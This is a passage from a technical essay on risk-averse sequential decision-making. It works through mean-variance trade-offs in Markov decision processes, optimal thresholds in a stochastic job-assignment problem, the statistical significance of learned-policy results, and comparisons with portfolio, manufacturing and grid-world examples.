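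For example, suppose each of the seller's two offers is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The second offer still averages 0.5, so a risk-neutral seller is indifferent between accepting and refusing a first offer of 0.5, and the mean return is 0.667 either way. But the variance is 0.167 if the seller refuses and 0.111 if they accept, so even the slightest risk aversion cuts the variance by a third without lowering the mean. No policy here has a variance below 0.111, so raising λ further changes nothing.

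*Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (Jaquette, 1973) turns this kind of tie-breaking into a criterion called moment optimality. It ranks policies first by their mean discounted return. If the means are equal, the policy with the smaller mean squared return, and therefore the smaller variance, ranks higher. If those are equal too, the policy with the larger mean cubed return ranks higher, and the comparison continues through the higher moments, favoring smaller even moments and larger odd ones.

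Jaquette showed that this is equivalent to being slightly risk-averse. The reason is visible in the expansion of exponential utility:

−E[exp(−θG)] = −1 + θE[G] − θ²E[G²]/2 + θ³E[G³]/6 − …

When θ is small enough, a difference in one term outweighs any differences in the terms after it. The ranking of policies therefore depends first on the mean, then on the mean square if the means are equal, and then on the mean cube if the mean squares are also equal.

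Finding the policy with the lowest variance among those with the highest mean is also easier than the general problem. These policies all have the same mean, so their variances differ only in the expected squared return. Xia and Yu note that several earlier papers used this fact to turn the task into an ordinary expected-value problem. Liu and Liu (1997), in *Markov Decision Programming*, call the task the two-moment optimal problem.

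If only one policy has the highest mean, slight risk aversion does not change which policy is best. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, prove this for exponential utility and calculate a range of θ over which the risk-neutral policy is guaranteed to remain best. The range is proportional to the mean lost by taking a wrong action once and inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. With ten steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and a loss of at least 0.1 from any wrong action, the guarantee covers θ up to 2 × 0.1/10² = 0.002. The true range may be much wider.

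### Trading in jumps

As risk aversion increases further, the best policy in a finite problem changes abruptly at certain values and stays the same in between. A two-step example in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows how large these jumps can be. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision-maker sees the result, then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at the second step.

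The risk-neutral policy always chooses 1, so the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Another policy chooses 1 only if the first step paid 0, so the total is always 1. This lowers the mean by 0.5 and the variance by 0.25, so the second policy is better when λ exceeds 0.5/0.25 = 2. No value of λ selects a policy between these two. At λ = 2 the two policies tie, and the loss of mean equals the ceiling.

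This policy achieves certainty by throwing away a reward after good luck. It never ends with more than the risk-neutral policy, and half the time it ends with less. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a mean–variance objective can lead a decision-maker to seek out losses after unexpectedly large rewards in order to keep the variance small. The seller who refuses an offer close to 1 does much the same.

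Randomising between policies can fill the gaps between jumps, but it can greatly reduce the mean. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives a reward with a mean and variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed 0.5, a decision-maker who can't randomise must choose the certain 0. Choosing the risky action with probability p gives a mean of p and a variance of 2p − p², so p can be as high as 0.29. Halving the variance therefore reduces the mean by 71%, because the random choice between actions adds variance of its own. For the same reason, randomising never improves the highest achievable value of the mean minus λ times the variance. It helps only when there is a fixed limit on the variance.

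In problems with many states, the jumps may be small enough to look like a smooth curve. For exponential utility, Marthe and colleagues prove that if rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, each change of policy almost certainly alters the action in only one state at one step.

### A portfolio example

*A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022) gives an example in which giving up very little mean brings a very large fall in variance. An investor has three units of cash. A liquid asset pays interest of 0.03 and can be sold at any time. The alternative locks up money for three steps, pays interest of 0.4 or 1 depending on market conditions, and defaults with probability 0.1.

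The risk-neutral policy has a mean of 0.4507 and a variance of 1.3468. With a variance weight of 1, the best policy has a mean of 0.4384 and a variance of 0.3071. The investor gives up 2.73% of the expected profit for 77.2% less variance. The standard deviation falls from 1.16 to 0.55, so the investor loses only 0.02 of expected profit per unit reduction in standard deviation.

The loss of 0.0123 is also far below the ceiling of 1.04. The risk-averse policy is better than the risk-neutral one for any weight above 0.012, so a weight of 1 easily justifies the switch. Only five policies are ever best as the weight varies, so this trade-off also changes in jumps.

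The risk-averse policy is what investors call a ladder. It puts one unit at a time into the locked asset, so the investments mature at different times. Each default then affects less of the money, and the payments arrive more evenly.

The 77.2% reduction is in the variance of the discounted per-step rewards, not of the total. Three units invested together would mature together and pay out in a lump sum every third step, so part of the reduction may reflect a smoother payment schedule. The variance of the investor's total profit may have fallen by a different percentage. The example is also small and its interest rates are invented, so while it is evidence that variance can be reduced this much with little loss of mean, it doesn't show that this is typical.

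Whether Ma and colleagues' algorithm finds the ladder depends on its starting guess of the mean. The algorithm finds the best policy when variance is measured around that guess, replaces the guess with that policy's mean, and repeats. It found the ladder from a guess of 1, but from −1 it ended up keeping everything in the liquid asset, which always earns 0.09. Both policies stay within the ceiling, but the all-liquid one gives up 80% of the mean, nearly 30 times as much as the ladder does.

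## What happened when both policies were learned for the same problem?

The probabilities are known in the two-offer problem and the portfolio example, so the best policies can be calculated. A program that learns a policy from sampled episodes can also lose mean return through its own errors. Ruszczyński and Zhang trained a risk-neutral and a risk-averse policy for the same assignment problem, and revised their results in November 2026. When rewards involve no further chance once a job's value is known, both objectives have exact solutions, which show what the program should have learned.

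### Matching jobs to workers

Derman, Lieberman and Ross posed the problem in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (1972). Each arriving job goes to one of the remaining workers, and the reward is the job's value times the worker's weight. There are as many workers as jobs, and the decision-maker learns a job's value only when it arrives. In the original version, the weight is a probability, such as the worker's chance of success. Khatibi and Jacobson mention organ transplants, revenue management and asset sales as applications in *Generalized Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (2018).

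Suppose a job of value c arrives when n workers remain. The other n − 1 workers will each do one of the n − 1 jobs still to come. Let w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ₋₁ be the average values of the jobs they will do, from the lowest-weighted worker to the highest. The decision-maker matches n job values, c and the w's, with n weights. The total is highest when the values and weights are in the same order, because if a lower-weighted worker has the better of two jobs, swapping them raises the total. For example, if c is the third-smallest of the n values, the job should go to the worker with the third-lowest weight.

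The w's therefore act as thresholds, and the decision-maker can calculate them backwards from the last job. There are three possibilities for the worker with the jth-lowest weight:

- If c is between wⱼ₋₁ and wⱼ, this worker does the job.
- If c is smaller, a lower-weighted worker does it. Worker j moves down one rank and will do a later job worth wⱼ₋₁ on average.
- If c is larger, a higher-weighted worker does it. Worker j keeps the same rank and will do a later job worth wⱼ on average.

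Before the current job arrives, the average value of worker j's job is therefore

E[min(max(C, wⱼ₋₁), wⱼ)],

where C is the random value of the current job. The lowest-weighted worker has no lower limit in this formula, and the highest-weighted worker has no upper limit. These averages are the thresholds for the job before.

For job values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the last job is worth 0.5 on average, so with two jobs left the only threshold is 0.5. With three jobs left the thresholds are 0.375 and 0.625, and with four they are 0.305, 0.5 and 0.695. The thresholds depend on the distribution of job values and the number of jobs left, but not on the workers' weights.

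The two-offer problem is the case of two jobs and two workers with weights 0 and 1, where giving a job to the worker with weight 1 means accepting the offer. On average, the worker with weight 0 gets a job worth 0.375 and the worker with weight 1 gets a job worth 0.625, which is the seller's mean return. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2019), in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, derive the rule for any number of offers the same way, giving one worker a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Khatibi and Jacobson note that if k workers have weight 1, the problem becomes one of accepting k offers.

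### The same rule with more pessimistic job values

In *Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem with Threshold Criteria* (2013), Baharian and Jacobson had already studied a risk-averse version of the problem, in which the goal is to minimise the probability that the total reward falls short of a target. This goal can conflict with maximising the mean. A seller who only wants to avoid getting less than 0.4 should accept any first offer of at least 0.4, although accepting only first offers of at least 0.5 gives a higher mean. Baharian and Jacobson later showed that, as the number of jobs grows without limit, one policy can both minimise the chance that the reward per job falls short of its target and achieve the highest long-run mean.

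Ruszczyński and Zhang instead use the nested two-draw measure. They show in Proposition 2 that the best policy under this measure still matches ranks, but it uses the risk-neutral thresholds for the more pessimistic distribution F + ϰF(1 − F).

The proof depends on what can differ between two draws of the next state. Once the decision-maker has assigned the current job, the remaining workers are the same in both draws, and only the value of the next job varies. A more valuable job never makes the decision-maker worse off, so the worse draw is always the one with the less valuable job. Taking the worse of two outcomes is therefore the same as taking the smaller of two job values, whatever the workers' weights. The average value of worker j's job becomes

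wⱼ₋₁ + ∫ (1 − F(s))(1 − ϰF(s)) ds, with s running from wⱼ₋₁ to wⱼ.

When ϰ = 0, this is the risk-neutral formula. With two uniform jobs, the threshold is ½ − ϰ/6, so ϰ = 0.5 gives the 5/12 found earlier for the seller.

Some nested measures give thresholds that depend on the weights. Under nested mean minus λ times variance, the threshold for two uniform jobs and two workers with weights b₁ and b₂ is ½ − λ(b₁ + b₂)/12. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.417 for weights of 0 and 1, but 0.35 for weights of 0.8 and 1.

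The experiment had eight jobs. Applying the two formulas repeatedly gives the thresholds for the first one, with rank 1 being the lowest-weighted worker.

| Threshold between ranks | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.180 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.603 | 0.708 | 0.820 |
| Risk-averse, ϰ = 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.743 |

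The risk-neutral policy assigns a first job worth 0.55 to the fifth-ranked worker, while the risk-averse policy assigns it to the sixth. The risk-averse decision-maker uses good workers sooner instead of saving them for better jobs that may not come. The two policies choose different workers for about 58% of first jobs, and those workers are always one rank apart.

The effect on the mean is much smaller. If the eight weights are also uniform between 0 and 1 and change from run to run, the mean return is 2.4437 under the exact risk-neutral policy and 2.4293 under the exact risk-averse policy, a loss of 0.0144, or 0.6%. Under the risk-averse policy, the highest-weighted worker's job is worth 0.826 on average instead of 0.836, and the lowest-weighted worker's job 0.171 instead of 0.164.

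### How the program learns the thresholds

The program isn't given these formulas. For each stage, it learns to estimate the value of assigning the current job to a particular worker and then following its policy. The estimate is a weighted sum of numbers called features. One feature is the job's value times the chosen worker's weight, and the others are the weights of the workers who would remain, in order. The first stage has eight features, and each later stage has one fewer.

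These features suit the problem because, when the job's value fully determines the reward, the exact value of an assignment is a weighted sum of them. The correct coefficient is 1 for the current reward, and the coefficients for the remaining workers are the thresholds. Ruszczyński and Zhang chose the features with this in mind, but had the program learn the coefficients from simulated episodes.

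In each new training episode, the program does the following:

1. It starts at the last stage and works backwards through the decisions stored from all earlier episodes. Each stored decision comes with two sampled outcomes. For each outcome, the program adds the reward to its current estimate of the best that can follow.
2. It combines the two totals using the two-draw formula. With ϰ = 0 this is just their average.
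3. It finds the coefficients that best fit these combined values across all stored decisions, using least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. It then moves back one stage and uses the new coefficients there.
4. After reaching the first stage, it runs a new episode and picks the assignment with the highest estimate at every stage. The estimates include a small bonus for assignments unlike those it has already tried, so that it keeps exploring.
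5. At each decision in the new episode, it samples two possible outcomes, stores both, and continues from one of them at random.

The slow part is finding the best next assignment for every stored outcome, because the program repeats this search in every episode. Over 5,000 episodes, it would revisit past episodes about 12.5 million times, with several searches on each visit. Ruszczyński and Zhang therefore also tried what they call lazy learning, in which the program repeats the search for each stored decision with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it reuses the assignments that were best at the last search and corrects for the average improvement from recent searches. The paper's guarantee on learning speed applies only to the version that repeats every search.

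### A check against the known optimum

Ruszczyński and Zhang first tested whether the program could find the risk-neutral policy. They drew job values and worker weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained for 5,000 episodes. To make learning harder, they used Bernoulli rewards, which equal either the full value of the job or zero. The probability of receiving the full value is the worker's weight, so the mean reward for each assignment, and therefore the best risk-neutral policy, stays the same.

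They then compared the learned policies with the exact one over 10,000 further episodes.

| Policy | Outcomes sampled per decision | Training time (seconds) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | – | 2.4492 |
| Full learning | 1 | 1,150 | 2.4475 |
| Lazy learning | 1 | 603 | 2.4477 |
| Full learning | 2 | 1,907 | 2.4486 |
| Lazy learning | 2 | 835 | 2.4488 |

The exact policy averaged 2.4492 over 10,000 episodes, which is within sampling error of the calculated mean of 2.4437. The learned policies averaged at most 0.0017, or 0.07%, less than the exact policy. Lazy learning with two outcomes came closest, and its shortfall of 0.0004 was not statistically significant. It also took less than half as long as full learning with two outcomes. Ruszczyński and Zhang suggest that searching less often may stabilise the method.

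### What risk aversion changed

For the main comparison, Ruszczyński and Zhang used lazy learning with two sampled outcomes for both policies. The policies differed only in the mixing weight ϰ (printed as α in one passage of the paper), which was 0 for the risk-neutral policy and 0.5 for the risk-averse one. They trained and tested one pair of policies with deterministic rewards, where the reward is exactly the job's value times the worker's weight, and another with Bernoulli rewards. The tests again covered 10,000 episodes.

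| Rewards | Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Risk-neutral | 2.4488 | 0.6076 |
| Deterministic | Risk-averse | 2.4320 | 0.5848 |
| Bernoulli | Risk-neutral | 2.4515 | 0.8822 |
| Bernoulli | Risk-averse | 2.4273 | 0.8713 |

With deterministic rewards, risk aversion lowered the mean by 0.0168, or 0.7%, and the standard deviation by 0.0228, or 3.8%. That is a loss of 0.74 units of mean for each unit of standard deviation removed, compared with 0.30 for the seller in the two-offer problem at the same ϰ.

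With Bernoulli rewards, the risk-averse policy's mean was 0.0242 (1.0%) lower than the risk-neutral policy's, and its standard deviation was 0.0109 (1.2%) lower. The mean therefore fell by 2.2 units for each unit of reduction in standard deviation. With deterministic rewards, the mean fell by less and the standard deviation fell by more than twice as much.

The Bernoulli case is harder for two reasons. First, the extra chance of earning nothing from a job more than doubles the variance of the return. Second, Proposition 2 no longer applies, because the worse of two draws may now be the one in which the current worker fails, even if the next job is more valuable, so the features can only approximate the risk-averse values.

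### How much of the difference could be luck?

Ruszczyński and Zhang don't report standard errors for this comparison or say whether both policies were tested on the same episodes. If each policy had its own 10,000 episodes, the standard error of each mean is its standard deviation divided by 100. For roughly normal returns, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 1/141 of its value. The results below combine the two policies' errors and are all calculated from the published figures.

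| Difference between the policies | Size | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, deterministic rewards | 0.0168 | 0.0084 | 1.99 |
| Standard deviation, deterministic rewards | 0.0228 | 0.0060 | 3.82 |
| Mean, Bernoulli rewards | 0.0242 | 0.0124 | 1.95 |
| Standard deviation, Bernoulli rewards | 0.0109 | 0.0088 | 1.24 |

A difference is significant by the usual standard if the ratio is above 1.96. The ratio for the fall in standard deviation with deterministic rewards is well above this. Both differences in the mean are borderline, and the fall in standard deviation with Bernoulli rewards is well within sampling error.

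Testing both policies on the same episodes would make the comparison more precise. If both face the same jobs and workers, much of the luck affects them equally and cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Ruszczyński and Zhang almost certainly used shared episodes in their earlier check against the optimum, because the t-statistics they give there imply standard errors of about 0.0003, while separate episodes would have given at least 0.008. If they also used shared episodes in the main comparison, and the correlation between the two policies' returns was 0.95 when rewards were deterministic, the standard error of the difference in means for that case would fall from 0.0084 to 0.0019. The loss in mean return would then be clearly significant.

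The Bernoulli result for standard deviation might remain uncertain even if both policies faced the same jobs and workers, because their successes and failures could still be separate. Judging by the deterministic results, job values and weights account for slightly less than half of the variance of Bernoulli returns, so the correlation between the policies would be below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the ratio only from 1.24 to about 1.4. The ratio would pass 1.96 only if the correlation were above roughly 0.77, which would require the policies to share most of the randomness in successes and failures too. The exchange rate of 2.2 is therefore very imprecise, and the data are compatible with no reduction in spread.

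The evidence for a loss in mean performance is stronger with deterministic rewards, because it doesn't depend on the test episodes alone. The means of the exact policies differ by 0.0144, close to the measured difference of 0.0168. Ruszczyński and Zhang report only one trained policy for each setting, but the seed is unlikely to explain the measured loss, because most of it matches what the objective itself should produce. This comparison isn't available for the Bernoulli case, because the exact risk-averse policy is unknown.

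The deterministic exchange rate is still rough. Without shared episodes, the 95% range for the reduction in standard deviation is 0.011 to 0.034. Dividing the exact loss of 0.0144 by these limits gives an exchange rate between about 0.4 and 1.3.

Ruszczyński and Zhang say the differences are small because "risk is difficult to control in this problem." Much of the spread comes from the job values and worker weights, which the policy does not affect.

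## When does a problem leave little room to control risk?

The assignment problem is simple enough that one can trace its variance to particular sources and so measure how much of the spread a policy could have changed.

### Splitting the variance by stage

The law of total variance says that learning a random fact X splits the variance of the return G into two parts:

Var[G] = Var[E[G | X]] + E[Var[G | X]].

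The variance of the return can be split into how much the expected return varies with a fact X and the average variance that remains once X is known. In a sequential problem, the decision-maker learns such a fact at every stage, so the split can be repeated.

Let x_h be the state at stage h, r_h the reward there, and V_h(x) the mean of all rewards from stage h onward when the policy starts from state x. Over H stages,

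Var[G] = Var[V₁(x₁)] + the sum over h of E[Var[r_h + V_{h+1}(x_{h+1}) | x_h]],

where V is zero after the last stage. The first term is the variance that the initial state settles. Each later term is the expected variance that one stage adds. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the recursion behind this formula for any fixed policy, adapting a result that Sobel published in 1982.

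In the two-offer problem, the initial state is the first offer. With a threshold of 0.5, the expected return given the first offer is that offer if it is at least 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. This expected return has a variance of 0.026. The second offer has a variance of 1/12 but matters only in the half of runs where the seller refuses the first, so it adds 0.042, giving the total of 0.068 found earlier. Lowering the threshold to 5/12 slightly raises the variance from the first offer, to 0.027, and cuts the variance from the second to 0.035.

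A policy can therefore change the variance either by changing how often a run reaches a risky draw, as the seller does here, or by changing how strongly the rest of the return depends on that draw. It can't change the probabilities of draws that come from outside, such as the size of an offer.

### The split in the assignment problem

The same calculation works for the eight-job assignment problem with deterministic rewards. The table gives values calculated for this example under the exact risk-neutral policy and the exact risk-averse policy with ϰ = 0.5.

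| Source of variance | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Worker weights | 0.1743 | 0.1740 |
| Job 1 | 0.0234 | 0.0237 |
| Job 2 | 0.0235 | 0.0230 |
| Job 3 | 0.0236 | 0.0222 |
| Job 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0214 |
| Job 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0206 |
| Job 6 | 0.0243 | 0.0197 |
| Job 7 | 0.0250 | 0.0190 |
| Job 8 | 0.0268 | 0.0189 |
| Total | 0.3686 | 0.3427 |

The totals correspond to standard deviations of 0.607 and 0.585, which match the values that Ruszczyński and Zhang measured for their learned policies. The exact risk-averse policy lowers the mean return by 0.0144 and the standard deviation by 0.0218. That is a loss of 0.66 units of mean per unit reduction in standard deviation, a firmer estimate than the earlier range of 0.4 to 1.3.

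More than half of the variance comes from the worker weights and the first job's value, which are known before the first decision and contribute 0.198 under both policies. The nested two-draw measure can't target this part, because it evaluates each initial state separately and doesn't penalise differences between them. It acts only on the variance that jobs 2 to 8 add, which falls by 15%, from 0.171 to 0.145.

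The reduction comes mostly from the later jobs. The risk-averse policy uses good workers sooner, so the workers left at the end tend to have low weights, which reduce the effect of a job's value on the return. The last worker's squared weight averages 0.23 under the risk-averse policy and 0.32 under the risk-neutral one.

### The part that no assignment changes

Another way to split the return separates what the assignment affects from what it doesn't. Let C̄ be the average value of the eight jobs and B̄ the average weight of the eight workers. Every worker does exactly one job, so the return equals

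8C̄B̄ + the sum over jobs of (job value − C̄)(assigned worker's weight − B̄).

The first term is the same for every assignment. The second, the matching term, is positive when better workers get better jobs and negative when they get worse ones.

The first term has a mean of 2. Both averages have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/96, so the first term's variance is 64 × [(1/4 + 1/96)² − 1/16] = 49/144, and its standard deviation is 7/12, or about 0.583.

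If workers are assigned at random, the matching term has a mean of zero and a variance of 7/144, and it is uncorrelated with the first term. The return then has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.624. The risk-neutral policy has a higher mean, 2.44, and a slightly smaller standard deviation, 0.607. Three very different policies thus have standard deviations between 0.585 and 0.624, although their means range from 2.0 to 2.44.

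The risk-averse policy's standard deviation is only 0.002 above that of the first term alone. The first term's variance is 0.340, and the risk-neutral policy's variance is 0.028 higher, while the risk-averse policy's is 0.002 higher. The risk-averse policy therefore removes about nine-tenths of the excess variance, but that excess was small.

The matching term still varies under the risk-averse policy. Differences in the worker weights alone give it a variance of at least 0.007. The total excess can be smaller than that only because the matching term tends to be low when the first term is high. The policy assigns its best workers early in case later jobs are poor. If the later jobs turn out well, those workers have already gone to less valuable ones, and the loss from this mistake partly offsets the gain from the better jobs.

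For the same reason, the standard deviation can fall below 0.583. If the decision-maker follows the risk-neutral policy when the average worker weight is below 0.5 and assigns workers at random when it is above, careful matching raises the return only in the runs with poor workers. This policy narrows the spread by wasting good workers. The standard deviation falls to about 0.53, but the mean falls to 2.22, a loss of about 3 units of mean for each unit of standard deviation removed.

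### Exogenous randomness

Dietterich and colleagues call part of a state exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, whatever the decision-maker does. In their example, an operator adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network to reduce the number of customers with slow connections. That number also depends on how many customers there are, where they are and the weather, none of which the operator controls.

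In some problems, the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that depends on the actions. The mean of the exogenous part is the same under every policy, so any policy that maximises the mean of the other part also maximises the mean of the total. A risk-neutral planner can therefore ignore the exogenous part.

They leave out the exogenous reward to speed up learning. The number of simulated runs their bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance, so this can save many runs. With random assignment, for example, the matching term has one-eighth of the variance of the full return, so estimating its mean would take one-eighth as many runs. But the actual return would be as variable as before.

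A risk-averse planner can't always ignore the exogenous part, because the variance of a sum includes a covariance:

Var[total] = Var[exogenous part] + Var[controlled part] + 2 Cov[exogenous part, controlled part].

If the two parts are independent under every policy, the covariance is zero and the exogenous part adds a fixed amount to the variance. The same policy still maximises the mean minus λ times the variance, but it reduces the standard deviation by less. Suppose the seller in the two-offer problem also receives an unrelated payment with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 5/12 still reduces the mean by 0.0035 and the variance by 0.0059. But the standard deviation of the total falls by only 0.0029 instead of 0.0116, so the exchange rate rises from 0.30 to 1.2.

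If the two parts are related, the policy may be able to offset one with the other. Suppose the seller instead owns an asset that pays 1 minus the first offer. The risk-neutral seller still uses a threshold of 0.5 and gets 1.125 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A seller who always takes the first offer gets exactly 1, which removes all the risk and lowers the mean by 0.125. Without the asset, always taking the first offer would increase the standard deviation to 0.289. Uncontrollable randomness leaves little room for risk reduction only if no action offsets it.

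### What random rewards add

A Bernoulli reward is either the job's full value or zero. When a worker of weight b does a job of value c, this randomness adds c²b(1 − b) to the variance. With random assignment, it adds 8 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 0.44 over the eight jobs.

The difference between the published Bernoulli and deterministic variances is 0.409 for the risk-neutral policies and 0.417 for the risk-averse ones. Risk aversion therefore did not measurably reduce this noise. Every worker still has to do a job, and moving a job to a neighbouring worker barely changes the chance of failure.

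Adding 0.41 to the variance of both exact policies gives standard deviations of 0.882 and 0.868. The standard deviation then falls by 0.015 instead of 0.022, so the exchange rate rises from 0.66 to about 1, even though the policies haven't changed. The published results gave a rate of 2.2, which is very imprecise.

### What makes risk hard to control

The assignment problem combines four conditions that leave little room for a risk-averse policy:

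- Most of the randomness is exogenous. Job values and worker weights come from outside, and the policy decides only how to pair them.
- The decision-maker must use every resource. No policy can leave out a risky job or hold back a worker, so the total always contains the same eight values and eight weights.
- The available actions have similar spreads. When the two policies disagree about the first job, they choose workers one rank apart, whose weights differ by 1/9 on average.
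- There is no safe option and no hedge. If the decision-maker could exchange every job in advance for a guaranteed value of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall to 0.41 and the mean to 2.0.

A planner can still have room to control risk when it is forced to use its resources. In Abdin's satellite missions, the spacecraft must keep inspecting as long as it can reach another satellite, yet risk-averse policies cut the variance by about half. The spacecraft usually can't reach every satellite, so the planner can leave out some of the dangerous ones.

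### A manufacturing problem with more room

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, found a much larger reduction in a simulated factory that makes superconducting wire. The wire's quality depends on its critical current, the largest current it can carry without resistance. The policy adjusts a heater's current and voltage over 200 steps and receives a higher reward when the critical current is higher. The simulator predicts the critical current with a model fitted to 58,240 measurements from a real production line.

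The experiment used five penalty weights, ten random training seeds per weight, and 40 test runs per trained policy. The exchange rates below are calculated from the results.

| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | – |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 0.31 |

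Panda and colleagues' main result is for a weight of 0.01, which lowered the standard deviation by 63% and the mean return by 3.8%. The average critical current fell more, by 6.3%, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. A weight of 0.1 gave the same standard deviation with a higher mean, so the 0.01 policy gives up more mean than necessary. They call a weight of 1 counterproductive for both the mean and the spread, but it has the lowest exchange rate of the four weights.

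These weights aren't directly comparable to λ because the algorithm penalises fluctuations in its value estimates during training, as a stand-in for the variance of the return. The ceiling of λ times the variance removed therefore doesn't apply, and a larger weight may not produce a smaller spread.

The large reduction is partly due to how Panda and colleagues set up the simulator. They added noise whose variance is 1 in the middle of the heater's operating range and rises to 4.2 at its limits, with a further increase when the controls change abruptly. A cautious policy can therefore reduce noise by staying near the middle and changing the controls gradually. The researchers based the location of the noisy zone on the production data and fixed it before training, but they chose the size of the increase themselves.

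The result also depends on how strongly each action moves the heater, because a calmer region helps only if the controls can reach it and keep the process there. Panda and colleagues tested three settings of this control gain and used 1.5 for their main results. At 0.75, the adjustments were too weak to change the critical current meaningfully within 200 steps. At 2.0, the best penalty weight reduced the standard deviation by only 13%.

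The baseline is uncertain too. Panda and colleagues trained a second set of policies using a different estimate of variability. With a penalty weight of zero, both sets should be ordinary risk-neutral policies, but their standard deviations were 6.78 and 4.48. The gap of 2.30 is more than half of the headline reduction of 4.26. The best risk-averse policy in the second set also had a standard deviation of 2.52, a 44% reduction from 4.48, at an exchange rate of 1.18. Each figure covers runs from ten separately trained policies, so differences between those policies may account for some of the spread.

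The loss in mean return is small partly because Panda and colleagues chose the penalty weight that reduced the standard deviation most without lowering the mean by more than 5%. Their results show that a policy in this simulator can greatly reduce risk with little loss of mean return, but they don't show that this is generally true.

### When avoiding risk is nearly free

Panda and colleagues also tested their method in a "puddle world", a 12-by-12 grid with a goal worth 50. Ordinary squares give no reward. Squares in a central region give random rewards that average zero, so crossing it adds risk but no expected reward. A detour around the region lowers the mean only by delaying the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduces the goal's value by 1%.

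With a penalty weight of 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to 500, cutting the standard deviation by 59%. The mean return stayed between roughly 35 and 40. In a version with continuous positions, the variance fell by 40–50% with a similar mean.

The grid is a good test of whether an algorithm can detect and avoid noise. But we can learn little from it about how much mean return an agent must give up to reduce risk in other problems, because its designers made the noisy region no more rewarding than the rest. Investors and mission planners usually face risky options that have higher average returns.

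### A test to run beforehand

If the lowest variance that any acceptable policy can reach is close to the variance of the risk-neutral policy, no risk-averse objective can reduce variance much, however good the learning algorithm. It is worth estimating this gap before training a risk-averse policy.

The first step is to simulate the risk-neutral policy and measure its variance. In large problems, estimating the variance from every possible starting state this way would take too many runs. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, offer a method for this. For a fixed policy, let J(x) be the mean of the remaining rewards from state x and M(x) the mean of their square. If r(x) is the reward in x and y the random next state, then

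J(x) = r(x) + E[J(y)]

M(x) = r(x)² + 2r(x)E[J(y)] + E[M(y)].

The variance is M(x) − J(x)². The equations for J and M are linear, so a program can learn both from simulated runs with standard methods for estimating values. When the program approximates J and M separately, the estimated variance can be negative, so Tamar and colleagues add a constraint to prevent this.

The second step is to search for a policy with low variance, for example by training with a very large penalty weight. The search needs a minimum mean, since a policy that always earns nothing has no variance. Without one, the result is only an upper limit on how much the spread can be reduced. The seller can cut the standard deviation by at most 13%, and only by giving up a fifth of the mean. A learned policy may also miss the lowest possible variance, so a small reduction is convincing only if several different searches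 agree.

By the ceiling derived earlier, the best policy for mean minus λ times variance lowers the mean by at most λ times the gap between the risk-neutral policy's variance and the lowest reachable variance. If that gap is small and λ is moderate, both the reduction in variance and the loss in mean will be small.

A quicker check is to compare the standard deviations of policies that behave very differently. In the assignment problem, even random assignment has a standard deviation within 3% of the risk-neutral policy's, which suggests that risk will be hard to control. In Yu and Shen's ten-state problem, the two simplest policies have standard deviations of 12 and 0.3, which shows that risk won't be hard to control there.

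A smaller gap also takes more test runs to detect. With 10,000 separate runs per policy and roughly normal returns, a reduction in standard deviation must exceed about 2% to be statistically significant.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the risk-averse policy with the risk-neutral one. Percentages are relative to the risk-neutral policy, and all exchange rates are calculated. The satellite row covers a single choice between a safe and a dangerous inspection of a satellite worth 2.5. The bandit is a second experiment by Ruszczyński and Zhang, in which a decision-maker divides money among options with unknown average rewards. The portfolio row uses the variance of discounted per-step rewards. The other rows use the spread of the total, which is discounted in the wire and puddle-world problems. The problems also differ in length, which affects the exchange rate, so small differences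 between rows mean little.

| Case | Mean lost | Standard deviation removed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle world, weight 0.1 | about 0 | about 32 (59%) | about 0 |
| Portfolio | 0.0123 (2.7%) | 0.606 (52%) | 0.02 |
| Satellite, one inspection | 0.55 (18%) | 4.64 (100%) | 0.12 |
| Two offers, threshold 5/12 | 0.0035 (0.6%) | 0.0116 (4.5%) | 0.30 |
| Ten-state problem, nine steps | 4.5 (20%) | 11.7 (98%) | 0.38 |
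| Superconducting wire, main result | 2.25 (3.8%) | 4.26 (63%) | 0.53 |
| Assignment, deterministic, exact policies | 0.0144 (0.6%) | 0.0218 (3.6%) | 0.66 |
| Assignment, deterministic, learned policies | 0.0168 (0.7%) | 0.0228 (3.8%) | 0.74 |
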